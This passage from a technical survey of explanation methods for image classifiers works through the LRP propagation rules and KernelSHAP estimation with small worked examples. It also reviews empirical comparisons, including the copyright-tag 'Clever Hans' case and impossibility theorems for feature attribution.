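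In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) add a second requirement, that no relevance score be negative. A map that meets both requirements must be blank whenever the class score is zero. Without the second, it could contain large positive and negative scores that cancel out.

Defenders of LRP also distinguish between explaining an output and explaining its slope. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compares LRP with gradient maps on networks trained to play the video game Breakout from screen images. The LRP maps highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnels that the networks had learned to dig through the wall of bricks. The gradient maps peaked around the ball instead of on it, and did not respond to the tunnels. This is evidence for dividing the output among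 the inputs rather than measuring its slope, but it does not show that one conserving rule is better than another.

The objection to conservation is that it rules out very little. Montavon and colleagues themselves give two extreme examples, a map that spreads the class score evenly over all pixels and one that gives the whole score to the first pixel. In the three-pixel network these are (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0). Both maps conserve the score and have no negative values, but they depend on nothing in the network except the score. Bach and colleagues give another example, in which each input's share of the score is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. Every share then has the same sign as the score, so the map for an image with a positive score can't show any evidence against the class.

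Bach and colleagues suggest an ordering condition to narrow the choice of rules. If a neuron has positive relevance and a positive input sum, an input with a larger positive contribution should receive at least as much of that relevance as an input with a smaller one. This is sensible, but the 0-rule, the γ-rule and the z+ rule all satisfy it in the three-pixel network and still assign different relevances.

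Conservation can also conflict with the effect of removing a pixel. Suppose the class score is 3, and setting pixel x1 to zero lowers it by 2, while setting pixel x2 to zero lowers it by 3. A conserving map cannot match both drops, because its relevances must sum to 3 and the drops sum to 5. The drops exceed the score because part of it depends on x1 and x2 together. Every conserving method has to divide such joint effects between pixels, but conservation does not determine how. It seems best to treat conservation as a convention that sets the units of relevance and tells us little about whether a map is faithful.

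### The z+ rule as a local Taylor expansion

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among LRP rules had been mainly heuristic, and they derive some of the rules from a more general idea. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus, for each input, the slope there multiplied by the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called a root, the products alone account for the function's value:

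R_i = (slope at the root) · (x_i − root value of x_i)

A good root would be the original image with only the object removed, but such an image is hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near the original image can return one that looks identical. Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time.

Take a neuron h_j = ReLU(Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j) whose inputs are zero or positive and whose bias is zero or negative. Lower every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction t, leave the other inputs alone, and stop when the neuron is about to switch off:

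Σ_i z_ij + b_j − t · Σ_i z_ij⁺ = 0, so t = h_j / Σ_i z_ij⁺

Each of the lowered inputs has moved by t · x_i, and the slope is w_ij, so its share is

R_i = w_ij · t · x_i = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · h_j

which is the z+ rule. The conditions on the inputs and the bias guarantee that t never exceeds 1. A neuron with a positive bias might still be active after all those inputs had reached zero.

For h2 in the three-pixel network, the positive contributions add up to 3 and the activation is 1, so t is 1/3. Lowering x1 by a third, from 3 to 2, while keeping x2 at 1 gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The z+ rule therefore in effect explains h2 by comparing the actual x1 of 3 with an x1 of 2. Bach and colleagues consider it an advantage of LRP that it needs no second image for comparison, though under this derivation it still makes a separate comparison for each neuron.

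Searching for the root differently gives other rules. Choosing the nearest root in any direction gives the w²-rule, which splits relevance by the squares of the weights and ignores the pixel values. The three-pixel map becomes (1.83, 1.33, −0.17), so the absent pixel x3 has a nonzero score again. A third rule, z^B, is for pixels with a known minimum and maximum.

Montavon and colleagues prove that these rules conserve relevance and keep it positive in a network with one hidden layer whose units are summed. They tested this with a network of 400 hidden units that detected a handwritten digit next to a distractor. They held its biases at or below zero throughout training, and the summed relevance matched the output as predicted. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at its nearest root failed to account for a large fraction of the output.

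The derivation is harder for deeper networks, because the relevance of a middle neuron depends on the layers above it in a way that may have no known formula. The paper instead assumes a relationship modelled on the one-layer case. The derivation therefore gives a reason for using the z+ rule to split relevance at a single neuron, but it doesn't show that the finished map is a Taylor expansion of the classifier.

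### Why the 0-rule is gradient×input

The 0-rule's map of the three-pixel network, (0, 3, 0), is identical to the gradient×input map, and the same happens in every ReLU network. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of each neuron equals its activation multiplied by g_j, the slope of the class score with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the activation is the class score and the slope is 1. For the layer below, the 0-rule gives:

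R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j · g_j

An active ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so a_j equals z_j and the two cancel. An inactive one adds nothing. What remains is

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·g_j = a_i · ∂S_c/∂a_i

with the sum running over the active neurons. The relation therefore also holds one layer down, and so on to the pixels, where a_i is the pixel's value.

Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the ε-rule, apart from the stabilizer, is gradient×input with the slope of each non-linear function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, the slope and the ratio are equal. They credit Shrikumar and colleagues, and also Kindermans and colleagues, with earlier proofs of the ReLU case, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives it differently. For a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, the ratio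 grows without limit near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units.

The proof requires z_j to include the bias. If an implementation leaves the bias out to conserve relevance, its map is no longer gradient×input. In a network with biases, the 0-rule therefore generally cannot both conserve relevance and match gradient×input.

The cancellation also avoids division by numbers close to zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends computing the rule as gradient×input, which has no fraction to stabilize and so needs no arbitrary ε.

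Because of this equivalence, a comparison on a ReLU CNN that lists gradient×input and LRP with the 0-rule as separate baselines may be counting one method twice. The 0-rule also has every fault of gradient×input, including assigning zero to the saturated pixel x1 and depending on how the images are encoded.

### Mixing rules by layer

Practitioners rarely use the 0-rule throughout a deep CNN today. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe its maps for deep networks as overly complex, an effect of "gradient shattering", in which gradients become more erratic as networks get deeper. The αβ-rule gives cleaner maps, but using it in every layer makes the maps for different classes look almost the same.

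We can see why by adding a second class to the three-pixel network, with the score h1 − 2·h2, which is 2 for our input. The z+ rule at the output drops the negative contribution of h2 for both classes and passes all the relevance to h1. The maps are (2.25, 0.75, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0), which look identical after rescaling, although the negative weight of h2 is twice as large for the second class. With the 0-rule at the output and the z+ rule only below it, the maps are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which still differ after rescaling.

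The αβ-rule also assumes positive activations, but a class score at the output can be negative, which may reverse the signs in the whole map.

The usual solution is to use different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a common pattern: the 0-rule or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, and often a "flat" rule at the first layer. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, and using it in more layers makes the map coarser. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a variant that combines the 0-, ε- and γ-rules. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of CNNs in geoscience, includes two mixtures of rules among its methods.

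Before Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran their test, the case for mixtures was based on how the maps looked. They tested VGG16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, which can each contain objects of several classes. For each map, they computed the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box. They also computed a weighted version, which multiplies this share by the image area divided by the box area, so that small objects count for more. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a weighted score of 1.

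| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, share in box | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share in box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Mixture, α = 1, flat first layer | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| 0-rule in all layers | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| αβ-rule in all layers, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
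| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that also blocks negative signals on the way back.

Mixtures of rules clearly performed best on PASCAL VOC. The 0-rule did worse on ImageNet, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to the greater depth of VGG16 (21 layers rather than 13). The αβ-rule did badly on PASCAL VOC, where it tended to highlight every object in the photograph.

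The ImageNet result is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The mixture with α = 1 put a smaller share of relevance in the box than either guided backpropagation or the αβ-rule alone. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that mixing matters more than fine-tuning the parameters. But with α = 1, mixing raised the weighted ImageNet score by only about 0.1, while changing α from 1 to 2 within the mixture raised it by about 0.2.

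The test also measures localization rather than faithfulness. To justify the test, the researchers covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. The class score fell further when the object was covered, which supports the assumption that these networks, on average, rely mainly on the object.

### The classifier that recognized horses by a copyright mark

In LRP's best-known result, a classifier relied on something other than the object. *Analyzing Classifiers* compares a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarizes the statistics of small patches from all over the image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The paper adapts LRP to this design by splitting the score among the features of the summary, then among the patches with the ε-rule, and finally evenly among the pixels of each patch.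 As a check, the paper replaces regions with noise and finds that the score falls faster when they are replaced in order of relevance than in random order.

The Fisher vector classifier and the CNN recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, reports that the CNN's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a tag in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

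The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the CNN's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The case is convincing because of these edits. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, a visible watermark received high scores even from networks that had not learned to use it, so a bright corner in a map is a reason to test the classifier but does not show that it uses that corner. The horse case is also weak support for the rules that people now use on CNNs, because the classifier was not a neural network and needed its own version of LRP.

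The same study also found that a CNN had learned to use the padding at the borders of photographs to recognize aeroplanes. Looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the maps to a common size and sorted them into clusters. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images formed four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, source tags in upright photographs, and source tags in wide photographs. The CNN's clusters revealed its unexpected use of padding, which a manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed. The researchers had padded the photographs because the network required square images, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

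### LRP on CNNs today

LRP remains in regular use, partly for practical reasons. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) uses it to select the neurons that a written explanation should mention. The paper's reasons are that LRP scores neurons as well as pixels, has done well in many faithfulness studies, and has stable open-source software. A method that only hides parts of the image does not score the network's internal neurons.

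Researchers are still proposing new rules. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) redefines a neuron's contribution so that the calculation never divides by a value near zero and has no parameters to set. If it works, it would remove much of the ambiguity about what "LRP" means in a results table. The paper reports maps that are more concentrated on the object, and better accuracy than earlier LRP variants when only a small percentage of the most relevant pixels are compared. Both results come from the method's developers, and the first is again about localization. The paper leaves attention layers, which need their own propagation rules, to future work.

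## KernelSHAP on images

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to estimate Shapley values for any model. KernelSHAP runs the classifier on altered copies of the image and records the class score each time, whereas gradient maps and LRP use the network's weights and activations. Because of this difference, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts gradients and the αβ-rule of LRP as a game played backward through the layers, treats KernelSHAP as a distinct, complementary game.

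### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players. A function v gives the profit v(S) that each coalition S (any subset of the players) earns without the others. A player's marginal contribution is the rise in profit when it joins a coalition, and this usually depends on who has already joined. The Shapley value is the player's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players can join. With M players:

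φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without player i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list the four axioms that only this division satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the profit of all players minus the profit of the empty coalition.
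- Null player: a player who never changes the profit gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute equally get equal values.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's values add up too.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different axioms. Their main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. They conclude that any other additive method of scoring features to explain a prediction violates either efficiency or consistency.

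Efficiency resembles conservation in LRP, except that Shapley values sum to the difference between the class scores of the image and the reference input, whereas LRP relevances sum to the image's class score.

### The game on an image

The players are regions of the image. The value of a coalition is the class score when only its regions are visible and the reference input fills the rest. In the three-pixel network each pixel can be a player, which gives eight coalitions. For the input (3, 1, 0), the class scores are:

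| Visible pixels | Hidden pixels set to 0 | Hidden pixels set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 2 |
| x1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 3 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 2 |
| all | 3 | 3 |

With a reference value of 0, x1 adds nothing if it joins before x2 and adds 2 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1. Pixel x2 adds 1 if it joins before x1 and 3 if it joins after, which averages to 2. Pixel x3 never changes the score. The map is therefore (1, 2, 0), which adds up to 3. The saturated pixel x1, which gradient×input and the 0-rule scored at zero, now gets a third of the total. (LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also gave (1, 2, 0), but that is a coincidence.)

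With a reference value of 1, the score rises from 2 to 3 only when both x1 and x3 are visible, so x1 and the black pixel x3 each get half the credit and the map is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The actual value of x2 is also 1, so hiding it changes nothing, and its importance falls from the highest to zero.

Both maps satisfy every axiom. The axioms determine how to divide the coalitions' values, but those values depend on the regions and reference input, which someone must choose first. The uniqueness theorem therefore supports a particular KernelSHAP map less strongly than it appears to.

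Lundberg and Lee define hiding features as averaging the model's output over the values those features could plausibly take, given the visible ones. Replacing this average with a single run on a reference input, which gives the hidden features fixed values, requires assuming that the features are independent and that the model is linear, so that the output for the average input equals the average output. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are not independent, and a deep network is not linear. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP assumes independence by default.

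### Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP adapts an earlier method called LIME, which hides random superpixels and fits a linear model to the outputs. Both methods approximate the class score of a partly hidden image by a sum:

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i · z_i

Here z_i is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME weights the hidden images by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For a coalition with s of the M regions visible, the weight is:

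π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The regression minimizes the sum of π(s) · (v(S) − g(z))² over all coalitions. The weight is infinite when no region or every region is visible, so these two cases become exact constraints. The constant φ_0 must equal the score of the reference input, and the φ_i must add up to the image's score minus φ_0.

KernelSHAP gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 50 regions, a coalition of one region has a weight of 0.02, while one of 25 regions has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The nearly empty and nearly full coalitions show how a region affects the classifier's output when almost none or almost all of the other regions are present.

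A calculation by Musco and Witter helps to explain why the regression works. The weights are balanced so that every pair of regions overlaps to the same degree, which lets the equations for the coefficients separate. Each coefficient then reduces to a weighted sum over the partial coalitions that contain its region, plus a constant k that is the same for all regions:

φ_i = M/(M − 1) · Σ_{S containing i} π(S) · v(S) + k

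In the three-pixel network, all six partial coalitions have weight 1/3, because 2/(3·1·2) = 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3. The factor in front of each v(S) is therefore 3/2 · 1/3 = 1/2. With a reference value of 0, the coalitions containing x1 score 0, 3 and 0, those containing x2 score 1, 3 and 1, and those containing x3 score 0, 0 and 1. Half of each total gives 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. These add up to 4.5 instead of the required 3, so k is −0.5, and adding it to each value again gives (1, 2, 0).

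The coefficients are the exact Shapley values even though the linear model fits badly. It predicts 1 for the image with only x1 visible, where the actual score is 0, and it is off by 1 for four of the six partial coalitions. A KernelSHAP map can therefore give the correct Shapley values and still poorly predict the network's score when particular regions are hidden.

### From a photograph to a map

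On a photograph, the procedure is:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels, or into squares.
2. Choose a reference input.
3. Run the classifier on the whole image and on the reference input to get the two constraints.
4. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights. For each one, fill the hidden regions from the reference input and record the class score.
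5. Solve the regression. The sampled coalitions count equally here, because step 4 has already applied the weights.
6. Give every pixel the coefficient of its region.

Sampling is necessary because the exact regression needs the score of every coalition. With 15 regions there are 32,768 coalitions, which is manageable, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. A fast exact method that works for every network is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact Shapley values against a single reference input for networks with sigmoid units, unless P = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

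Using single pixels as features is usually impractical, even with sampling. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the regression needs about that many runs of the classifier before it has a unique solution. Lundberg and Lee used single pixels on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, with 50,000 samples, or about 64 per pixel. The same ratio would require about 3.2 million runs for a 224 by 224 image.

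Superpixels make KernelSHAP tractable on images, but the attributions then depend on the segmentation. Suppose a network scores "zebra" as 1 if the head, body and legs are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If each part is its own superpixel, each gets an attribution of 1/3. If the segmentation merges the head and body, the merged region and the legs get 1/2 each, although the network and the image have not changed.

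Segmentation also limits how precisely a map can locate anything. If a superpixel contains a watermark and some grass, the grass gets the same score as the watermark. Superpixels follow the colour edges in the photograph, so even a map of a badly trained network can have crisp, object-shaped patches. Therefore, only the scores of the patches, not their outlines, are evidence about the classifier.

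The choice of reference input in step 2 varies too. For example, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with the average of neighbouring pixels, which removes texture but may leave the colour nearly unchanged. Another option is to average over several reference inputs, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as a way of depending less on any one of them. KernelSHAP must then run the model on each coalition once for every reference input. For small tables of data, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, averaged over 100 reference inputs and 500 coalitions, or 50,000 combinations for one explanation.

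### Sampling error

Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same image can give different maps because they sample different coalitions. In the three-pixel network with a reference value of 0, suppose the sample contains only {x1} and {x2}. Their scores are 0 and 1, so the regression sets φ_1 to 0 and φ_2 to 1. The attributions must add up to 3, so the regression assigns the remaining 2 to x3, which has no effect on the output. The sum constraint still holds, so checking it can't reveal the error.

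In this example, adding each coalition's complement, {x2, x3} and {x1, x3}, to the sample makes the regression return exactly the correct values, (1, 2, 0). Covert and Lee (2020) proposed this technique, called paired sampling, in *Improving KernelSHAP* after studying where the method's error comes from. They compared KernelSHAP with a version that they could prove to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs. KernelSHAP had almost no bias in practice, so nearly all of its error came from variation between runs, which was still much smaller than the unbiased version's.

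Covert and Lee then counted how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy on four datasets. KernelSHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples as KernelSHAP with pairing, and about 9 times on average. The unbiased version without pairing needed 90 to 17,000 times as many.

They also suggest stopping KernelSHAP when the largest standard deviation among the scores is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest score. The variance appears to be inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many samples. This rule would be useful to report for a baseline method, because a fixed number of samples can be ample for one image and too small for another.

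Leverage SHAP changes KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities by using leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. Musco and Witter prove that the leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(M, s), so sampling by leverage means choosing a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 50 regions, KernelSHAP draws 23% of its samples from coalitions of size 1 or 49, compared with 4% for Leverage SHAP. The final regression corrects for the difference in sampling, so both methods estimate the same Shapley values.

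The main experiments used eight datasets and decision-tree models, for which exact Shapley values take little computation. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the datasets, relative to the size of the true values, with ten samples per feature. "Library" is the version in the SHAP software package, which already uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | Library | Leverage SHAP |
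| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 0.0300 | 0.00301 | 0.000249 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.00507 | 0.00257 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.00713 | 0.00505 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP reduces error by about 50% on average relative to the library version of KernelSHAP. The reduction was 29% on NHANES and 40% on Communities. Moving from basic KernelSHAP to the library version improves accuracy more than moving from the library version to Leverage SHAP on all four datasets except California, where the two improvements are similar. A comparison that uses a basic implementation may therefore understate how accurate KernelSHAP can be.

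Neither group tested image classifiers, and the gains might not carry over. Musco and Witter prove that a number of samples that grows slightly faster than M is enough for a nearly optimal regression fit. The resulting error in the Shapley values depends on how closely the best possible sum of region scores fits the network's output, and in their experiments the estimates got worse as that fit worsened. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the regions do not interact, the sampled regression is exact whenever it has a unique solution. Image classifiers probably have strong interactions, since the effect of an eye on the output can depend on whether the rest of the face is visible.

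Theory does not settle how much leverage sampling should help. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the error that remains after the leading term. Under this bound, the number of samples needed to keep the remaining error no larger than the leading term grows like M·log⁴M for KernelSHAP and M·log²M for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) finds M·log M growth for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP with either kind of sampling, but the constant in its bound is larger with leverage sampling (72 instead of 8). Such bounds are also very conservative. With 50 regions and scores between −1 and 1, the smaller of *Adalina*'s two bounds requires more than half a million runs for a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability.

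*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions to the regression, so that a pair of regions can have its own coefficient. With 50 regions, including every pair increases the number of coefficients from 50 to 1,275, and the number of samples that the method's guarantee requires grows at least as fast.

### Other methods called SHAP

GradientSHAP is one of several methods with names similar to KernelSHAP that do different calculations. It needs access to the model's gradients. As *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes it, the method adds noise to the image, picks points on the path from the reference input to the image, and computes the gradient at each point. It then multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the reference input, and averages the results. It scores individual pixels without superpixels.

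GradientSHAP's scores can differ from Shapley values even without sampling error. In the three-pixel network, the second hidden unit stays active along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0), so the gradient stays at (0, 3, −1). Without added noise, GradientSHAP gives (0, 3, 0), the same as gradient×input, while the Shapley values are (1, 2, 0). KernelSHAP includes the image with only x2 visible, for which that hidden unit is off, but the line never passes near that image.

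In a results table, "SHAP" could mean KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP or a learned estimator such as FastSHAP. Deep SHAP, which also comes from Lundberg and Lee's paper, passes scores back through the layers much as LRP does. A learned estimator is a second network trained on many images to predict the Shapley values, and it explains a new image in a single pass. Musco and Witter regard this setting as incomparable with theirs, because a learned estimator uses information from other inputs, while KernelSHAP starts afresh for each image. Training takes time, and the predictions could be poor for images unlike those in the training set.

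### Images that the network has never seen

KernelSHAP evaluates the classifier mostly on images unlike those it was trained on. With 50 regions and the usual sampling probabilities, about a third of the sampled images show fewer than ten regions, and the reference input covers the rest. Picard and colleagues found that networks can be confident even when given only a reference input, so part of a KernelSHAP score may reflect the network's response to grey patches.

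Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills the hidden regions with plausible content, which would avoid the patches but can give nonzero scores to pixels the network doesn't use. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the training data, and the network uses only the first, with a score of f = x1. Both pixels are 4 in the image and average 0 in the data. If only x2 is visible, a plausible fill sets x1 to 4, so x2 appears to contribute as much as x1 and the Shapley values are (2, 2). With a fixed reference input of 0, they are (4, 0). Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found that this conditional form of SHAP gives large scores to irrelevant features.

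A fixed reference input seems preferable for testing faithfulness, because a region that doesn't affect the network's output then always gets a score of zero. However, the scores are computed partly from the network's outputs on images that it would never receive in use.

### Whether the averages answer anyone's question

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values don't do what people want from a measure of feature importance. They say that treating features as players in a game introduces mathematical properties that may not match what we expect of an explanation. They also find that Shapley-based explanations fall short of established accounts of what people expect from explanations. They make an exception for narrow settings in which the values have a clear interpretation.

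Lundberg and Lee had reported contrary evidence. They asked 52 people to divide a profit among three men, who had earned it according to the best score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the profit was $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In another study, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method similar to LRP. But these participants were dividing credit in situations that were small games, so the result is little evidence about whether people want a division of credit when they ask about a photograph. Agreement with people's answers also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

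The sickness example also shows that a Shapley value, being an average, can differ from what a feature contributes in every order. The score was 5 with either symptom alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Each symptom gets a Shapley value of 1 because it adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions and inputs, exact Shapley values are nonzero for a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and zero for a relevant one. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. This existence result doesn't establish how often a trained image classifier would behave this way. The paper also uses a stricter idea of relevance than the null-player axiom, which guarantees zero only for features that never change the output in any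 coalition.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues make a more general argument. They consider someone who reads an attribution score and wants to infer how the output responds when that feature changes a little. For instance, would brightening a pixel raise the class score? They treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model, and prove that under certain conditions:

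specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality, so no test based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem's conditions are:

- The attribution method is complete (the efficiency axiom) and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
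- The question is about changes of at most some amount δ from the feature's actual value.
- The reference input, or at least some of the reference inputs, lies outside that range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.
- The test has to work for every model in that set, including the worst case.

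A KernelSHAP attribution doesn't show whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the class score, as two one-pixel models illustrate. In both, the pixel's value is 0.8 and the reference value is 0. In model A, the class score equals the pixel value. In model B, the score rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.6, then falls by 1 per unit, reaching 0.8 at the actual value. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8 in both models, but brightening the pixel slightly raises A's score and lowers B's.

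The gradient distinguishes A from B, since it is positive for one and negative for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the range is small enough. They also show that complete and linear attributions can fail outside the worst case. For a very simple family of one-variable models, the sign of such an attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

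Their experiments on images are less informative than the theorem. The researchers trained ten CNNs on each of three small-image datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP performed close to chance, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. SHAP was also at a disadvantage, because there were too many subsets of pixels to sample accurately and the researchers used the SHAP package's image explainer, which hides groups of pixels. The methods differed more on tabular data, where the local methods sometimes did much better than chance, while SHAP was near chance in almost every case.

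Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model enough times to answer it directly. Under an assumption about how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies that these tests all concern a model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, while a SHAP value describes a single point. According to the paper, SHAP's true limitation is how it handles interactions between features, which the tests cannot detect because they change one feature at a time. The paper is right about the theorem's scope, but it also accepts that a positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, although many people read these maps that way.

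When KernelSHAP is applied to superpixels, it is more natural to ask how hiding a region changes the score. The theorem does not cover this question, because hiding a region moves it all the way to the reference input. The Shapley value does not answer it directly either. In the three-pixel network, setting x1 or x2 to zero lowers the score by 2 or 3 respectively, but their Shapley values are 1 and 2. Someone who only wants the effect of hiding each of 50 regions can measure it exactly with 51 runs, one on the full image and one for each hidden region. KernelSHAP is useful when the effect of hiding a region depends on what else is visible and someone still needs one number per region.

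Two other results suggest that the difficulty extends beyond Shapley values. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one additive score per feature can't represent certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Both can be informative only if we already know that the model belongs to a more restricted class.

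## Why comparisons include these three methods

Only two of six comparisons on image classifiers from 2025 and 2026 include all three of saliency maps, LRP and KernelSHAP, although these methods have a reputation as standard baselines.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output attribution maps and compares it with 14 existing methods on images. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the few image regions that best support a prediction. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) proposes a method for Vision Transformers that separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. The other three are the 13-method benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the watermark study by Clark and colleagues, and *Playing the Network Backward*.

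| Paper | Gradient saliency | LRP | KernelSHAP | Stated reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes, library defaults | Yes, ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.25 | Yes, 10 samples | "Widely adopted" |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | Yes | Yes, γ-rule with ε = 0.1 and γ = 2, and AttnLRP | Yes, 2,208 samples, 80 superpixels | Standard backward methods |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Yes, absolute values | AttnLRP, on one model | No, GradientSHAP | Coverage of four families |
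| Clark and colleagues | No | Yes, ε-rule and αβ-rule | No, GradientSHAP | Popularity; match with a 2019 study |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Protocol of earlier papers |
| Su and Luo | No | Transformer adaptation | No | None given |

(AttnLRP is a version of LRP with extra rules for attention layers. The settings for *Playing the Network Backward* are those for its Vision Transformer.)

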